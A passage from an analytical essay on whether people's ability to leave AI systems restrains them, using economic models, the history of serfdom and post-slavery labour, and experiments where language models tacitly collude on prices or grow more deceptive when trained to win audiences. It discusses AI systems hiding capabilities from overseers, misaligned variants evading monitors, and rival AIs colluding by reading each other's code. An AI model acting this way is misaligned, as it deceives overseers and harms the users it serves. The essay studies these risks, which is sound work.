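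Even a θ near 0 gives any one person little leverage. AI systems depend on electricians, but not on any particular electrician, and even less on a particular chatbot user. When a user leaves, the company that runs the chatbot loses her subscription, and for now that loss gives her more leverage than AI's overall dependence on humanity does.

### What would show that independence was rising

Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much of the labour, chips and power it uses still requires people. For a given job, researchers could compare what AI agents achieve with and without human help. If the agents complete 100 useful software changes with help and 70 of equal value without it, θ for that job is about 0.7.

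Averaging such results over many jobs would be misleading, because some jobs are essential to all the others. If AI could write software almost unaided but could keep only 5% of its electricity supply running, its overall independence would be closer to 5% than to the figure for software. The most informative measurements would therefore be of the steps that still need the most human work. They might include the hours of labour behind each chip and how long a power station or data centre can run without staff.

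Physical records of this kind would also be harder for a system to manipulate than test results. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, capable systems, aligned or not, would have a reason to hide their abilities. Systems might have the same reason to appear more dependent on people than they were.

The threshold for people's wellbeing, x_h, also needs tracking. It falls when AI helps people produce more from the same resources. A rise in the cost of housing, food and energy relative to people's incomes could be an early sign that AI's owners are outbidding them. Wages alone would be a poor guide to θ, because the chokepoint result implies that the pay of interchangeable workers can fall while AI still depends on their work.

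## The view that competition can increase what is taken

Several AI systems can take from the same person at once, whereas the discussion so far has treated rival systems as alternatives to one another. A person's shopping assistant might steer her towards expensive products while her bank's system adds hidden charges and a stranger's agent tries to defraud her. If she drops the assistant, the other two can still reach her, and she has more money left for them to take.

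Competition among systems can raise the total they take if they can take from people outside their own areas. Thompson's model excludes this possibility by letting each system take only from people in its own area.

### What one taker leaves, another takes

Economists call this a common-pool problem, and their usual example is a fishery. A crew that leaves young fish in the water to grow gains nothing if another crew catches them the next day.

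Suppose a woman's savings of 100 will grow to 120 in a year, and a system that could seize them has a discount factor of 0.9. If no other system can reach the savings, this system does better to wait, because 120 next year is worth 108 to it today. Now suppose a second, identical system can reach them too. If both wait, they split the 120, which is worth 54 to each of them today. If only one waits, the other gets all 100. If neither waits, they get 50 each. Each system therefore does better to seize the money now, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both waited.

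Two patient systems that met repeatedly might learn to take less, a form of tacit collusion. Collusion hurts people who are choosing between systems, but it can protect people whom all the systems can rob, so here it would help the woman, at least for a while.

### Gatekeepers who each control a permit

The economists Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, drew the same distinction among officials who take bribes. If an applicant can get her passport from any of several offices, a clerk who demands a bribe loses her to another office, and competition pushes bribes towards zero. She can't avoid bribes this way if she needs several permits and a different agency controls each one. Their example was post-communist Russia, where a foreign investor might have to bribe a ministry, the local government and the central bank separately. Each agency could block the whole project, so the investor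 couldn't replace one with another.

To see what this does to the total, suppose that the number of people who go ahead with a project is 100 minus the total charge. A single official who controls everything and charges c collects c(100 − c), which is largest when c is 50. If two officials each control a necessary permit and charge a and b, the first collects:

a(100 − a − b)

This is largest when a = (100 − b)/2. The second official faces the same problem, so each charges 33.3, and the total is 66.7.

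At that point, if one official cut his charge by 1, he would lose about 33 from existing applicants and gain about 33 from one new applicant, so he has no reason to do it. But the new applicant would also pay 33 to the other official, and the first ignores that gain. A single controller would count both payments and set a lower total. With more gatekeepers, each one ignores more of the damage:

| | Total charge | People who go ahead | Takers collect | People gain |
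|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals offering the same permit | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| One controller | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Two gatekeepers | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 556 |
| Five gatekeepers | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1,389 | 139 |

(People's gain is what their projects are worth to them minus what they pay.) Independent gatekeepers take more from each person who goes ahead, but they collect less overall because they drive so many people away. Bardhan (1997) likewise notes in *Corruption and Development* that the bribe per transaction may be higher when corruption is decentralised, even though centralised corruption may bring in more money.

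The same arithmetic applies to the people in the earlier example who produce less as a system takes a larger share. One system that nobody can leave takes half of their output, and they keep 25. Two systems that set their shares independently take a third each, and people keep about 11. Olson's settled bandit holds back because he alone collects from next year's harvest, so he has less reason to hold back when a second bandit also collects from it.

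### A person who needs several AI systems

A woman who sells furniture online might use one AI system to get her products in front of buyers, another to approve their payments and a third to arrange delivery. She can't make a sale without all three. If each has no substitute and sets its own terms, the systems are gatekeepers, and she would be better off with one company running them all. That company would have a reason to stop its delivery system from taking so much that she gave up the business.

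Rivals protect her when they compete to do the same job. Twelve AI companies would give her little protection if each controlled a different step that she couldn't skip. In the linear example, their charges would total about 92. If every step had two providers that undercut each other, the total could fall to zero, however many steps there were.

Competition for only some of the steps helps less than it might seem to. Suppose there are two gatekeepers, and a rival to one of them drives that gatekeeper's charge from 33.3 to zero. The other gatekeeper, now the only one charging the woman, raises its charge from 33.3 to 50. She still gains, because the total falls from 66.7 to 50, but the remaining gatekeeper takes half of the 33.3 that the rival saved her.

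How often people will face gatekeepers depends on how specialised AI systems are. A general-purpose model can write product listings, check accounts and plan deliveries, so a user can switch from many of the systems she depends on to another general model. Gatekeepers seem more likely where a system controls access to something besides its own abilities, such as a payment network or a marketplace with millions of buyers.

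### Systems that keep more may spread faster

Competition can also change which systems exist, because companies copy, modify and retire AI systems. If the ones that keep more resources for themselves multiply faster, systems that leave people very little will become common, even if no system changes its behaviour.

Mohseni works out when this happens. An aligned variant leaves people a share xₐ of the resources it handles, and a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources. On average, the two variants keep:

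aligned = 1 − xₐ

misaligned = 1 − σq

If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, misaligned ones spread when the expected sanction (σq) is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to people (xₐ).

Suppose that aligned variants leave people 20%, and that monitors catch a misaligned variant 30% of the time and take half of what it has. The expected sanction is 15%, so misaligned variants keep 85% on average while aligned variants keep 80%, and the misaligned variants spread. They would spread slowly, taking about 76 rounds of growth to go from 1% of the population to half. Monitors could stop them by catching slightly more than 40%. The more aligned systems leave to people, the heavier the sanctions have to be, because misaligned systems gain a larger advantage by leaving people nothing.

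Mohseni counts any loss, including the loss of customers, as a sanction, so exit can work against this kind of selection. If a misaligned variant gets 60% of its resources from customers, and all of them leave when they learn what it is doing, they have to find out at least a third of the time to stop it spreading. If half of them would stay because switching is too much trouble, the rest have to find out at least two thirds of the time.

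Sanctions can also weaken as misaligned systems spread. Mohseni considers a case where monitors are drawn from the AI population itself and only the aligned ones report what they see. If detection starts at a probability q₀, misaligned variants die out as long as their share stays below 1 − xₐ/(σq₀), and take over if it rises above that. With xₐ at 0.2, σ at 0.8 and q₀ at 0.5, the threshold is one half. Exit has a similar weakness, because customers who leave a misaligned system are less likely to find a better one as more systems become misaligned.

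Competition between AI systems can be bad for people even when the systems care about them. If several systems value human wellbeing, a gift to people from one of them satisfies the others too, so each would rather another system gave. In Mohseni's model, a system gives only if every system that cares more has already given all it has. The systems that give then grow more slowly than the rest, so a single well-aligned system can't protect people for long.

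### Whether people would select for selfishness

This argument assumes that keeping more resources helps a system spread. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) doubt this. They argue that people use foresight when deciding which AI systems to keep and can choose docile, obedient ones, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish traits. They see AI development as closer to the breeding of domestic animals than to natural selection. They agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems escaped human supervision and reproduced by themselves.

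The comparison with dog breeding is a good objection to the idea that competition must produce selfish systems. But breeders can see whether a dog bites, and people can select against extraction by AI systems only if they can detect it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), examines how well they would have to detect it.

In their model, firms buy machines and decide how much electricity to give them. A machine's software determines how many copies of itself it makes before it starts making goods for people. An efficient machine makes exactly one, which is enough to replace it. Occasionally a copying error produces a machine that makes more.

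If buyers understand every machine's software perfectly, prices can solve the problem of machines that copy themselves too much. Such machines and their offspring sell for nothing. A firm that owns one would lose money by running it long enough to make extra copies, so the firm gives it less electricity and its line does not spread.

Ely and Szentes then suppose that buyers see only a noisy measure of how many copies a machine's parent made. They prove that, however small the noise, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only more machines and people have nothing to consume. People control the electricity throughout but can't tell which machines to unplug.

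The proof depends on very small amounts of cheating. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. The measure then exposes a machine that makes 1.01 copies only 0.5% of the time. Even if firms scrap all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves 1.005 on average and spreads. The measure exposes a machine that makes 1.03 copies 4.5% of the time, so that machine leaves about 0.98 on average and dies out.

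The result depends on three assumptions. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the limit. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely instead, the machine that made 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time and would die out too. They also assume that buyers judge each machine by a single reading. A firm that kept records would notice that a line growing by 0.5% a round had expanded by more than 60% after 100 rounds. Finally, they assume that nobody can rewrite a machine's software, but AI developers do this constantly. A complete collapse of human consumption therefore seems unlikely, but the model gives a reason to expect market discipline to remove blatant extraction more easily than slight extraction.

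### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to beat a competitor. Moloch is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

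For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who gave their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou used two training methods. In one, they trained the model on the messages that won. In the other, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought. They then compared the trained models with the originals on new material, and had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims and other problems. They told the models to be truthful throughout.

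With text feedback, the results were:

| Job and model | Contests won against the original | Messages with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

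Before training, a sales pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After training, the pitch praised its "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description never mentioned silicone. Campaign statements also became more populist, and in most cases the social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour more often.

The best-known figures from El and Zou's paper, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in the abstract but come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The increases in deception are also relative to a low starting rate. For Llama's sales pitches, a 14% rise meant about three more misleading pitches in every thousand.

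Three pitches in a thousand are too few to explain why the trained model won 56% of contests instead of 50%. Unless the checker missed a lot of deception, most of the advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Qwen's false sales claims rose by more than half under the simpler training method, yet it won almost no more contests. The experiment therefore shows that deception can increase when developers train models to win, but it doesn't show that the deception caused the wins.

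El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populism and misleading sales claims rose again. But on average, false claims in campaign statements didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

The audiences were simulated, but at least some of the gains carried over to real people. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama model and one by the trained model. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

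One reply is that the experiment shows the effect of competing for people who can't check what they are told. The simulated shoppers chose between two pitches and never received the product. They couldn't return a watch case that turned out to be plastic, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. In Mohseni's terms, the chance of detection was close to zero, so the shoppers imposed no sanction on false claims. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

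This reply seems right about sales, where buyers often discover a false claim when the parcel arrives. It is weaker for elections and news, because a voter may never learn that a statistic was invented and gains little by checking it. Better information also might not be enough if people prefer a system that flatters them.

AI assistants that shop for people could change this. El and Zou expect that sellers' systems may increasingly have to persuade buyers' systems, in which case training against simulated customers would closely match the real market. Few shoppers would bother to check a claim about silicone against the manufacturer's specifications, but a buyer's assistant could do it in seconds. If it did so reliably, the training that rewarded a false claim in the experiment would penalise that claim instead.

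## What happened when people could leave human rulers and employers

Landowners who relied on forced labour often tried to stop workers from leaving, whereas most of the models so far assume that the stronger side has to accept a person's outside option. These landowners hired guards, returned one another's runaways and pressed governments for laws against moving. Economists have used surviving contracts, wage records and prison registers to work out what happened to these workers when leaving became easier or harder.

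### Why employers use less force on people with somewhere to go

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can make leaving more painful. He first decides how much to spend on "guns," which stand for anything from armed guards to confiscating workers' identity papers. If a worker refuses his terms, she suffers a punishment g before she escapes to her outside option ū, so refusing is worth ū − g to her. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes success more likely. The employer can't see her effort, so he pays her when the work succeeds and punishes her when it fails.

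An AI system could also make it harder to leave. Suppose the system in the first worked example could spend 4 to raise the woman's switching cost from 15 to 35. Her outside option would fall from 80 to 60, so the system could take 40 instead of 20.

In the model, one more unit of guns lets the employer pay 1 less each time the work succeeds. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the unit saves him 0.6 on average, and if it succeeds 40% of the time, only 0.4. He therefore buys guns until:

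cost of one more unit of guns = probability of success

In this model, an employer buys fewer guns when the worker's alternative improves. He has to offer her more for success, which makes her effort more expensive, so he settles for less of it. Success then becomes rarer, so guns save him less. The worker gains from both the better alternative and the weaker threat, so if her alternative improves by 5 and the employer reduces his threat by 2, she is 7 better off.

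A rise in the price of what she produces has the reverse effect. Success is worth more to the employer, so he wants more effort from her and gains more from using guns. A coerced worker is therefore worse off under a more productive employer.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also allow for runaways who fall into the hands of another coercive employer. If γ is the probability of that, ũ is what free work would bring, and G is the average employer's level of guns, then:

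ū = ũ − γG/(1 − γ)

Suppose free work would bring 50 and G is 10. The outside option is 40 if half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, and 10 if four fifths do. Employers in this model never bid for workers, so workers' only protection is the chance of escaping coercive employers altogether.

### Why scarce labour brought freedom in the west and serfdom in the east

The Black Death of 1346–53 killed a large share of Europe's people and made labour scarce. Serfdom declined in western Europe, but landowners tightened it over the following centuries in much of eastern Europe, where populations had also fallen.

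To explain the east, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) argues in *The Causes of Slavery* that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together. Where land is plentiful and peasants can move, a landowner has to pay a peasant nearly everything the peasant produces, or the peasant will leave for another employer or a farm of his own. Landowners can then live off their estates only if the government takes away the peasants' right to leave.

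His main case was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 but had become serfs a hundred years later. The state needed soldiers and paid them in land, which was worth little without people to work it. Great landowners lured peasants away from the soldiers' smaller estates by offering privileges and protection, and many other peasants left for better soil along the Volga. Because the threat of losing peasants restrained the smaller landowners so effectively, they pressed the government to act, and it first limited and then abolished the right to move.

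Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain England, where serfdom didn't return after the plague. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain why scarce labour can either increase or reduce coercion. Scarcity raises the value of what each worker produces, but it may also improve her alternatives. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger.

Suppose a peasant's output is worth 100 to a lord, and the peasant could earn 60 from free work elsewhere, a gap of 40. After a plague, the output is worth 120. If towns compete for workers and those outside earnings rise to 90, the gap shrinks to 30 and lords coerce less. If there are few towns and outside earnings rise only to 65, the gap widens to 55 and lords coerce more. Western Europe had more and stronger towns, while eastern landowners had few towns nearby and could sell grain to western buyers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as a plausible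 reading of the history but don't test it.

### What plague did to serfs in Estonia

In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie later tested the link between labor scarcity and coercion by comparing 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757. On balance, lords coerced more where there was more land per worker. A comparison within a single year can't fully rule out that other differences between the villages explain this result.

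*Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) has a stronger design. Estonian manors kept registers of how much land each serf household held and how many days a week it had to work for the lord. The plague of 1710–12 killed about 57% of Estonia's people, but it struck neighbouring manors very unevenly. Raster found that, within a county, soil, roads, population density and other local conditions didn't predict where people died. The plague therefore made labour scarce on some manors but not others, almost at random.

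By 1732, lords were demanding an average of 27.5 days of work a week for each haken of land, a unit of about six hectares. A household usually held half a haken or less, and it could owe more than seven days a week because it sent several workers. Where population loss was one standard deviation greater, lords demanded about 2.2 more days per haken. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect of labor scarcity, his estimate more than doubled, but its margin of error ranges from almost no effect to about four times the 2.2-day estimate. Two earlier plagues had smaller effects in the same direction.

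These serfs had few places to go. The landowners, a German-speaking minority, controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways, whose language made them easy to recognise. Raster finds that scarcity increased coercion more where serfs' alternatives were worse, as the model predicts.

Estonia's landowners abolished serfdom between 1816 and 1819 but kept the labour dues for decades. Peasants could now move within the country if they registered with the police, and Raster used those registers to follow them. On average, they went to manors that demanded 2.28 fewer days of labour a week per haken than the ones they left. Part of that difference could arise even if people fled the harshest manors and chose the next one at random, but it still suggests that heavy dues drove people out. It doesn't show that lords lowered their demands to keep peasants from leaving. Many lords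 evicted peasants instead, and living standards generally fell in the decades after abolition.

### The sugar colonies after slavery

The British West Indies provide better evidence on whether exit improves the terms of those who stay. Slavery ended there in 1838, and former slaves immediately left the plantations in large numbers. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2020) follows 14 of these colonies until 1913, using the Colonial Blue Books, official volumes that recorded wages, exports and imprisonment.

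Wages jumped after emancipation, but by 1848 they had fallen back to where they were before. In a 2015 working paper, the same researchers describe how planters, who dominated the colonies' legislatures and courts, achieved this:

- They evicted workers who left in mid-season or refused to work long hours at harvest, and destroyed the crops on their garden plots.
- Colonial governments kept public land off the market, priced it too high or sold it only in large lots, so that few freed people could buy a farm.
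- Legislatures strengthened the laws against squatting, and magistrates treated trespass on an abandoned estate as theft.
- Trinidad, Guyana and Jamaica paid to bring in indentured workers from India, while many colonies restricted emigration.

Most of these measures made it harder to earn a living away from the plantation, which let planters pay less to the people who stayed.

How well leaving worked depended on geography. VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, the researchers' summary of their own work, compares Barbados with St Vincent. Barbados is low and suited to sugar throughout, and plantations owned over 95% of it. In St Vincent, sugar grew around the coast, and 70% of the land was public, including fertile hills where sugar grew poorly. Those hills had mattered little under slavery, because the island was too small for runaways to hide in. After 1838, freed people could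 settle there and grow food and cocoa. Because both islands had started with much the same plantation system, the researchers attribute much of their later divergence to the hills.

The main measure of coercion was the share of the population in prison, because laws against squatting were the form of coercion most likely to put people in jail. This measure misses most evictions and all the obstacles to buying land.

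The working paper measures planters' power by sugar's share of exports, over a period when the world price of sugar fell by about three quarters. Wages fell by 24% where sugar remained dominant, but where it disappeared, they rose by 20% and the imprisonment rate fell by 53%. Hurricanes wrecked the Virgin Islands' plantations, and many planters abandoned their land. Over 20 years, the ratio of wages there to wages in Barbados rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

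The later version reports larger effects. According to VoxEU, halving the plantations' economic power raised wages by 60%, whereas in the working paper only the complete loss of sugar produced a difference of about that size. UCLA Anderson Review reports a smaller difference, with wages rising 38% more in Grenada than in Barbados over 76 years. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is hard to explain without coercion or exit, because plantations were the main employers and wages should otherwise have fallen where plantations shrank.

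The researchers attribute about three quarters of the effect on wages to reduced coercion. That share is less certain than the overall effect, because the hills that weakened planters' control also gave people good land to farm. Workers with that alternative could have bargained for higher wages even under fair laws.

These workers gained most when they could leave plantation work altogether. Planters in the West Indies often bargained separately with their workers, so there was some competition among planters. But in Barbados, all planters benefited from the laws that kept people on the plantations, and having many possible employers helped workers there less than being able to leave for the hills helped workers in St Vincent.

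### Who wanted the exits closed

A landowner can't easily keep his peasants if his neighbour will take them in. To stop peasants from leaving, landowners competing for the same workers therefore had to cooperate, or a government had to force them to.

Russia's great landowners favoured free movement because they gained from it. Ivan the Terrible and the civil wars after his death weakened these landowners, and peasants lost powerful allies. Domar says he has no good economic explanation for why English peasants escaped a return to serfdom, but he guesses that a similar division among landowners helped. The plague probably didn't strike every estate equally, so landowners who had lost many workers would have wanted peasants to be free to move, while those who had lost few would not.

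Under the Master and Servant law, employers in industrial Britain could have workers criminally prosecuted for breaking their contracts to take better-paid jobs. Dippel and colleagues describe research by the economists Naidu and Yuchtman, who found that while the law was in force, rising demand for what workers produced didn't raise their wages. After the law was abolished in 1875, wages rose in the counties that had seen the most prosecutions, and wages everywhere responded more to demand. Of all these cases, this is the closest to a user's choice between AI systems, because workers were leaving one employer for a rival who offered more. Rival employers existed before 1875 too, but they helped workers much less when workers could be prosecuted for joining them.

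### Which parts of the record apply to AI systems

Like freed workers, people who want to leave an AI system need somewhere to go. Someone who could return to their old way of working without AI is like a freed worker in St Vincent, even if every AI system treats its users badly. If their old trade has disappeared, they are closer to a worker in Barbados. An early period of easy exit also may not last. In the colonies, freed people's higher wages lasted less than ten years before planters learned to use the law against them.

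Landowners in Russia, Estonia and Barbados used their power to stop people moving, which counts against Thompson's assumption that strong systems can't do this. The history also gives some reason for hope while rivals disagree about whether to let people move. Like the Russian magnates, an AI company that expects to win users from others has a reason to keep switching easy, while one that expects to lose users has a reason to obstruct it, as the smaller landowners did.

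It is less clear that better alternatives would make an AI system use less coercion. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, better alternatives reduce coercion only because the employer can't see how hard people work. If he could observe and dictate their effort, each unit of coercion would save him the same amount whatever their alternatives, so he would use just as much. Workers with better alternatives would still be better off, but only by the amount their alternatives improved. An AI system that monitored every keystroke would come close to being an employer who can observe and dictate effort.

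Estonian serfs also had the advantage that their dues were written down, so a person thinking of moving could in principle compare two manors. AI users may lack this advantage, because a system that takes from them covertly does not disclose how much it takes.

The largest difference between these employers and an AI system is that the employers all wanted people's labour, so losing workers hurt them and they went to great lengths to prevent it. As an AI system approaches full independence in Mohseni's sense, it has less to lose if people leave and less reason to trap them.

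Domar describes a human version of this. In a crowded society without technical progress, wages eventually fall to subsistence, and a free worker costs little more than a slave. Owning people becomes pointless and land becomes the valuable asset, so slaves become free "provided they stay poor". In sixteenth-century England, many landowners turned from crops to sheep, which need a lot of land and few workers. Peasants were already free to leave, but that gave them no bargaining power with a landowner who wanted their fields and not their labour.

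## Whether rival systems compete or collude

Landowners had to work together, or enlist a government, to stop peasants from leaving, but rival AI systems might not need to stop anyone from switching. If they tacitly collude and all take about the same large amount, people gain little by switching. Economists have a simple rule for when such collusion can last.

### How patient colluding rivals must be

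Suppose that n equal rivals could together take M from people in each period if none of them undercut the others. Each would get M/n. A rival that took slightly less than the rest would attract everybody and collect almost all of M, but only once, because the others would then start a price war that left nobody anything. For a system with discount factor δ, the two courses are worth:

colluding forever = (M/n)/(1 − δ)

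undercutting once = M

Colluding is worth at least as much when:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain collusion, two rivals need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Every rival has to meet the threshold, since a single impatient one could undercut the rest and end the collusion.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a more general version for two sellers, in which a price war may still leave them some profit. If a seller gets D by undercutting, C by colluding and W during a price war, it needs:

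δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − W)

A milder price war makes W larger, which raises the threshold and makes collusion harder.

Whether systems can sustain collusion depends on their discount factor over the time rivals take to respond. Suppose a system expects its developer to replace it, and its effective discount factor is 0.59 a year. If each system changed its terms once a year, it could collude with one rival but not with two. If rivals responded within a day, its discount factor over that day would be about 0.9986, high enough for several hundred systems to collude. Software can change its terms very quickly, so the prospect of replacement would do little to prevent collusion.

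Patience thus has opposite effects. Thompson's condition relies on it, because only a patient system gives up the chance to seize everything today. But patience also helps systems collude, which puts people back in the monopoly case. In the earlier example, people who could move to a rival kept 76 a year while their system collected 11.2, and the system needed a factor of at least 0.87 to settle for that. If the systems colluded instead, they could take half of everyone's output, collecting 25 from each person and leaving her 25. Suppose a price war would reduce what they collect to 11.2 again, and they respond to each other once a year. Two systems would need a factor of at least about 0.64 to collude, three would need 0.78, four 0.84 and five 0.88.

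With four rivals or fewer, any systems patient enough to leave people 76 are also patient enough to collude and leave them 25. With twenty rivals, the collusion threshold is 0.97, so systems with discount factors between 0.87 and 0.97 would not seize everything but couldn't collude. Faster responses would shrink or remove that range.

Patient systems could collude, but they could equally well settle on low terms. The rule doesn't determine which they choose.

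### Whether advanced systems would coordinate unusually well

Yudkowsky thinks rival AI systems would collude. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues that people can't play AI systems off against one another once the systems can reason about each other's code. He expects a group of sufficiently intelligent systems to behave much like a single agent.

Game theorists have shown how readable code could make this possible. Suppose two systems can read each other's programs before they act, and each runs the rule "take half of people's output if the other system runs this same rule, and otherwise undercut it". Neither gains by changing its rule, because the other would read the new one and undercut it. The arrangement works even if the systems meet only once and give no weight to future gains, so the threshold of 1 − 1/n no longer applies. Copies of one model might not need to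 read each other's programs, since each could predict the other's choice from its own.

Rival systems would face practical obstacles to colluding by inspecting each other's programs. A neural network's behavior can't easily be predicted by reading its weights, and companies keep the weights of their best models secret. A system would also need some assurance that its rival was actually running the program it had shown. Superhuman systems might overcome all of these obstacles, but nobody has shown that they would.

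In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues instead that even very capable systems can collude only under certain conditions, which developers can avoid creating. Systems with different training, knowledge and tasks are less likely to pursue the same outcome. A system that answers one question and then stops has nothing to gain from a later reward. If developers reward one system for finding faults in another's work, it gains by exposing them. For example, a shopper's assistant that got credit for every hidden charge it found would have little incentive to collude with a seller's system that added such charges.

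Much of the disagreement is about which systems people will build. Yudkowsky describes agents that have long-term goals and understand one another well, while Drexler describes systems that developers give limited tasks and can keep apart. Drexler's proposal also requires more variety than a market may supply, since models from different companies often make similar errors. A short-lived system is an unreliable cartel member, but under Thompson's condition it is also the kind most likely to seize everything at once. Drexler's approach avoids this risk only if such systems have no goals beyond their task.

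### What happened when AI systems set prices

The closest experiments are about pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simple learning programs compete as sellers. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each price has worked in each situation and updates it by trial and error. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price, as economists would expect from tacit collusion.

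Other researchers have argued that prices can stay high simply because such programs try too few alternatives. Q-learning also needs a lot of training, and competitors can exploit it, so it was never clear that firms would use it. However, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites some evidence from a real market, in research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

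Language models don't need special training to set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms for 300 periods. Each unit cost 1 to supply. If the firms charged p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of potential buyers was:

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 represents people who buy nothing. With this formula, firms that compete charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. The models didn't know the formula. They saw all prices from the last 100 periods and their own sales and profits, and they could leave notes for themselves. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and they couldn't communicate with each other.

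Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In the first, they stressed that the model shouldn't undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, and profits were close to a monopolist's with the first. The researchers repeated the experiment with the first set in February 2026, using GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

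To find out why prices were high, they returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The models' written reasons therefore affected what they charged, but this effect explains only part of the high prices.

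Fear of retaliation may not explain the rest, because the retaliation was mild. Even with the first set of instructions, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was only about 1 cent lower on average. Lee found something similar in cheaper models, which settled on a price early and then matched a new undercut with their own price cut only about a fifth of the time. A seller could therefore have profited by undercutting its rival. More capable systems might undercut more and compete harder, or they might learn to punish undercutting more effectively.

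### Whether patience and information mattered

Keppo and colleagues tested how patience affects prices, using a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters in a market with the same demand formula. They ran each version of the market ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. Two copies instructed to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80. Two copies that cared only about immediate profit settled at 1.47, the competitive price. When one copy of each kind competed, they settled at 1.62.

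Fish and colleagues used a weaker instruction, telling GPT-4 that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price barely changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the instruction. The two results are compatible because, by the rule for two sellers, a discount factor of about 0.4 is enough in this market to sustain the monopoly price, and a lower factor is enough to sustain a somewhat lower price. A mild preference for early profit therefore needn't end collusion. But a model that follows an instruction about patience may simply associate short-term thinking with low prices, without having worked out the economists' threshold.

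The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58 when only one of Keppo and colleagues' two sellers could see the other's past prices.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found an even larger effect in a market where all buyers went to the cheapest seller. When each agent saw the full record of everyone's prices and set a new price every period, prices stayed high and buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. Buyers kept 95% when each agent saw a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices, and every 25 or 50 periods chose a set of probabilities from which a program drew its prices.

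Bichler and colleagues altered one feature at a time in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used, to find out which change mattered. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the price increase. Letting agents choose probabilities instead of a single price did not have this effect.

They also tested PPO, a standard method that trains a program to maximise its total reward over time. When all buyers went to the cheapest seller, PPO mostly moved towards competitive prices, so pursuing long-term gain isn't enough to produce collusion.

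### Whether different models collude

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, which should favour Yudkowsky's prediction. Lee put models from four companies in a market with four sellers, using the cheapest model each company offered and as little reasoning as its settings allowed. He tried markets with one model, two models and all four, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. His index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn what a monopolist would:

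| Sellers | Average index | Runs with near-monopoly profits |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 17 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 16 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 5 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 4 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 19 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 3 of 20 |

The GPT sellers scored below zero because their prices drifted too high. They charged 2.62 on average, more than the 2.05 that a monopolist or a successful cartel would have charged, and lost so many buyers that they earned less than they would have by competing.

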